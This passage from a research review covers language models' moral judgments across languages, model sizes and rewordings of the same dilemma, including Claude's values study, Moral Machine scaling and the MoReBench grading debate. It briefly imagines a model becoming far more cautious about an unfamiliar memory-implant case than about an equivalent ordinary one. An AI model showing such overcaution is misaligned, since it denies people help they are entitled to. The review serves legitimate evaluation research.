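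Several dozen extra false alarms could also account for much of the difference in the Bengali scores, because only 48 of the 999 comments in one test were racist and only 70 in the other were threats. The two models come from different versions of Llama, so size may not be the cause.

Training on cultural examples had a clearer effect. The researchers generated about 1,000 examples for each culture from web searches and trained both models on them. The large model's Bengali average rose from 33 to 51, about level with the small model's 52, which fits the view that coverage matters more than size in Bengali. In Arabic, however, the large model stayed ahead after the same training, 68 to 57.

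### The values Claude expresses in different languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 real conversations in which people had asked for something subjective, such as advice about a job or feedback on their work. The sample was split equally among three Claude models and the 20 languages most used on Claude's website. Survey questions, by contrast, cover opinions that users may never request.

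A Claude model labelled which of 339 values, such as honesty or encouragement, each response expressed. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together and reduced them to four scales:

- deference or caution: accommodating what the user wants, or guarding against harm;
- warmth or rigour: encouraging the user, or insisting on accuracy;
- depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked;
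- candour or execution: admitting uncertainty, or producing a polished result.

The analysis adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked more and praised people's ideas and work. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.

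These are differences in averages, and conversations in any one language vary widely. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments. The labelling model also belongs to the model family under study. Anthropic checked for language bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but couldn't rule it out completely.

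Anthropic doesn't know whether this variation is a failure or a sensible adaptation. Conversational norms differ between languages, and a blunt reply that seems helpful in Russian could seem rude in Hindi. But Anthropic also suggests that training a model to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data. If so, some of the variation that looks like adaptation would be a gap in safety training.

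Whether a difference between languages counts as a failure probably depends on whether the substance changes or only the tone. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. Suppose the plan contains a serious accounting error. If Claude mentions the error gently in Hindi and bluntly in Russian, it has only adapted its tone, but if it leaves the error out in Hindi, it has failed the user.

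Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in documents in every language and counting how often the model reports them. Speakers of each language could judge the tone separately. They may well disagree with Anthropic about what a good answer sounds like. Pourdavood (2026) points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that particular groups of people write the principles used to train such models, and that the models may reflect those groups' culture.

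Anthropic's results don't show how any of this changes with model size, and they don't cover rare languages because the sample included only the 20 most used.

### A scaling law for driving dilemmas

The most extensive evidence on model size and moral judgment comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Participants from 233 countries and territories made 40 million choices about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The scenarios vary in nine factors, including the number of people, their age, and whether they are crossing the road legally.

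Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 such scenarios to 75 configurations of models with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. For each factor, he calculated how much it changed the model's choices. If a model spares young people 70% of the time and old people 30% of the time, for example, the effect of youth is 0.4. He then measured the distance between the model's nine effects, m, and the human ones, h:

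D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²].

Larger models were closer to the human average. The distance followed a power law,

D ∝ S^(−0.10 ± 0.01),

where S is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer. Halving the distance takes a model roughly 1,000 times larger, or anywhere from about 550 to 2,200 times if the exponent is off by 0.01. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. The smaller ones also differed more from one another.

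Models that reasoned at length before answering made choices closer to those of humans, and the difference was larger among small models. Takemoto's fitted values imply that reasoning reduces the distance from human choices by about 30% in a model with 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion, with no reduction at 1,000 billion.

The pattern held after he allowed for model family and release date, with a slightly larger exponent of 0.12. But he had to rely on estimates of the commercial models' sizes, and he couldn't separate the effect of size from those of more data and better training.

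Being closer to the human average may not be an improvement, either. Participants in the original experiment tended to spare people of higher social status. A model that ignored status would be further from the human average, but many people would consider it fairer. Most participants were also from Western countries, so the trend might differ if the same models were compared with the preferences of people elsewhere.

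### Why the Moral Machine is a familiar test

The score in Takemoto's study depends only on nine averages, which a model could learn from any article that describes the experiment's findings. Knowing that people prefer to save more lives, younger lives and human lives would improve its score considerably. Takemoto argues that memorisation can't explain his results, because the nine factors combine into so many scenarios that models are unlikely to have seen the same ones in training. That is a good argument against memorising individual answers, but not against learning the averages.

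A scenario can thus have new details but pose a familiar moral question. A car that must choose between two elderly doctors and three young cyclists may never have appeared in any text, but people have discussed that kind of choice for years. The scaling law shows that larger models better match human preferences about a well-known problem. The experiment had no set of unfamiliar dilemmas for comparison, so it did not measure the gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases.

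Fables raise a similar problem. *MORABLES* (2025) tested whether models could match fables to their morals, and only the largest models did well. Even those gave inconsistent answers to altered versions of the test, which suggests that they relied partly on memory. A model that has read a fable and its moral many times can match them without working out the connection.

### When the story stays the same but the telling changes

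Researchers can check for this kind of dependence by rewriting a dilemma without changing what happened. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this with 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole?, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four large models judged who was at fault in each version. The table shows how often their verdicts changed.

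| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (asking again) | 8.3% |
| Trivial detail added, altered or removed | 7.5% |
| Sentence added or altered to sway the judgment | 10.8% |
| Story retold from another point of view or without the forum's style | 24.3% |

Trivial details made no more difference than asking again. Retelling the story had a much larger effect, even though two reviewers who checked a sample agreed that the central conflict had stayed the same. Removing only the forum's typical language, while keeping the story in the first person, changed 21% of verdicts.

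This is about the closest existing research comes to measuring the effect of an unfamiliar form. The models' training data probably contains a huge number of posts in the forum's usual style and far fewer plain accounts of the same quarrels. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva note that the two versions can contain the same moral facts but be represented very differently in training data.

Familiarity may not be the whole explanation, though. The instructions were also adapted to each format, and changing the instructions alone had large effects. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 23% of verdicts, and letting the model answer freely changed 55%. The rewriting may also have subtly altered how responsible each person seemed.

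Reasoning didn't make the verdicts much steadier. Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19% of their verdicts across formats. Takemoto found that reasoning improved agreement with human averages, which is consistent with this result because a model can match human preferences on average and still be inconsistent about individual cases.

The models changed their verdicts most often in ambiguous cases. They changed 54% of verdicts that nobody was at fault, compared with 9% of verdicts that blamed only the other person. If unusual dilemmas also tend to be ambiguous, models' verdicts on them will probably be less stable, but part of that instability will be due to difficulty rather than rarity.

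Other irrelevant material can affect moral judgments more than a trivial detail does. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), researchers placed unrelated emotional content before moral questions. This shifted judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity, according to Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026).

None of these results shows a trend with model size. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared four large models from different companies, and they warn that their findings may not apply to smaller models.

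### One dilemma in familiar and unfamiliar versions

One of the forum posts came from a man whose girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. She asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, and she felt judged when he tried to nudge her out of it. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, and three of the models blamed him. One explained that he should have respected her autonomy.

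The situation is ordinary, and so is the main consideration, which is that she is an adult and may decide what to drink when the risk is hers. The same request for tea can become an unusual dilemma in different circumstances. The last two versions in this table are invented.

| Version | What is different | Should the judgment change? |
|---|---|---|
| He mentions that the day was warm | An irrelevant detail | No |
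| She wants to switch on a memory implant that makes her anxious | The technology is unfamiliar, but the risk is still hers alone | Probably not |
| She is a conjoined twin, and her sister gets the anxiety because they share a bloodstream | Her choice now affects somebody else's body | Yes |

In the twins' version, one twin tries to talk her sister out of drinking the tea. A model that relies on resemblance to the original case might tell her to respect her sister's autonomy, but the tea affects her body too. Both women have a claim to decide what enters their blood, and neither can exercise it without limiting the other. A good answer would recognise this and perhaps help them agree on a rule, such as drinking decaffeinated tea except on certain days.

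A model might make the opposite mistake with the implant, treating it as a new problem because the technology is strange and becoming far more cautious than it was about the tea. It should recognize that nearly the same considerations apply to both, unless the implant carries some further risk.

Comparing answers across such versions requires less moral agreement than judging whether each answer is right. People who disagree about how much the man should interfere can still agree that the shared bloodstream matters and the weather doesn't. If larger models more reliably responded to the relevant changes and ignored the others, that would be good evidence that scale helps with unfamiliar dilemmas.

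### Grading the reasoning

Benchmarks can also avoid requiring a single right answer by grading the considerations a model raises. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote roughly 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require the model to identify everybody affected, or to explain how it weighs two conflicting duties. As a check, other experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions to the same dilemmas, and both sides scored about equally well.

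Larger models didn't do better on the basic score. In each of five families, a small or mid-sized model scored highest. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion parameters met 56% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, while the 120-billion version met 49%.

This may be because the smaller models wrote more. The researchers graded the models' written reasoning, and a longer text has more chances to meet a criterion. When they divided each score by the length of the reasoning, the largest model came first in four of the five families. But this correction is severe enough that a model scoring 60 in 3,000 characters ranks below one scoring 50 in 2,000. Whether larger models appear to do better therefore depends on how heavily one penalises length.

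Zhu and Lazar argue that the criteria in *MoReBench* made models look worse than they are. Experts were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but Zhu and Lazar judged 44% of them too specific. After they used two language models to rewrite these criteria, the average score for 13 models' final answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Model size made almost no difference under either the original or the rewritten criteria. Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters scored 72.4 on the original criteria and 89.5 on the rewritten ones, while the version with 397 billion scored 71.4 and 89.6. Older small models scored lower, at 54 to 58 on a sample of 100 dilemmas, compared with 68 to 72 for three leading models. But when Zhu and Lazar asked models to list the considerations that a good answer should cover, the older small models' lists included 81% to 86% of what the experts had listed, nearly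 as much as the leading models' lists. The older models seem to have been able to identify the relevant considerations but not to use them well in their answers.

These results suggest that training can matter more than size for ordinary moral analysis. They are less informative about unusual dilemmas, because more general criteria may leave out what an unusual case requires. "Considers everyone affected" is a reasonable criterion for the twins, but a model could meet it with a stock sentence. A criterion specific to the case, such as "Recognises that they share a bloodstream", would check whether the model had identified the fact that the rest of the analysis depends on.

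The dilemmas in MoReBench are also not especially rare. Many come from a collection of everyday problems, and others from published ethics cases or standard concerns about AI. The experts didn't favour one verdict, but 83% of them were from the United States, Britain or Canada, and experts from elsewhere might have listed different considerations.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025) reports that models generally did better than non-experts on standard ethical stories, but notes that these stories already leave out most irrelevant information. In real life, a person first has to notice what matters. For example, a conjoined twin asking about tea may mention only in passing, in a long message about her week, that she and her twin share a bloodstream.

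A good answer to such a message wouldn't prove that the model understood the problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Testing several versions of the same dilemma makes imitation harder, since a model that only imitates is more likely to give conflicting answers.

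### What a test of rare dilemmas would need

Unfamiliar cases are hard to find. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) sought forum dilemmas that a model wouldn't recognise as coming from the forum. The study had a model rewrite each post in neutral language, then asked it three times whether the result looked like a post from the forum. Only 7.2% of the rewritten posts passed all three times. Even those may not have been rare moral problems, because the check covered only their style and source.

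MoralExceptQA, a 2022 test, covers possible exceptions to rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prompting a model to reason step by step improved its predictions of people's judgments about these cases. This is encouraging because deciding when to break a rule requires more than remembering it. But the result is about prompting, and doesn't show whether larger models handle exceptions better.

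No study described here combines dilemmas of known rarity, several sizes of the same model and a defensible standard for a good answer. Rarity is the hardest of these to establish. Researchers can count how much Hausa a model's training text contains, but text isn't labelled by dilemma as it can be by language, and how rare a dilemma is depends on how it is described. Quarrels over a twin's caffeine hardly exist, for example, although quarrels over a partner's health are common. If a model's training data is public, researchers could search it for the closest cases and have people judge whether any raise the same conflict.

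Researchers could pair each rare dilemma with a common one that people find equally difficult, and test every size of the model on both. Each dilemma would need versions with relevant and irrelevant changes. The people whose lives most resemble the case should help decide which changes are relevant, and the grading should allow for reasonable disagreement.

For less-documented cultures, there is often no standard for judging a model's answers. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart cover 92 countries, and a national average for Nigeria combines the views of Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo speakers. A community that has left little text for models to learn from may also have no survey to check them against, so researchers would first have to ask its members for their views.
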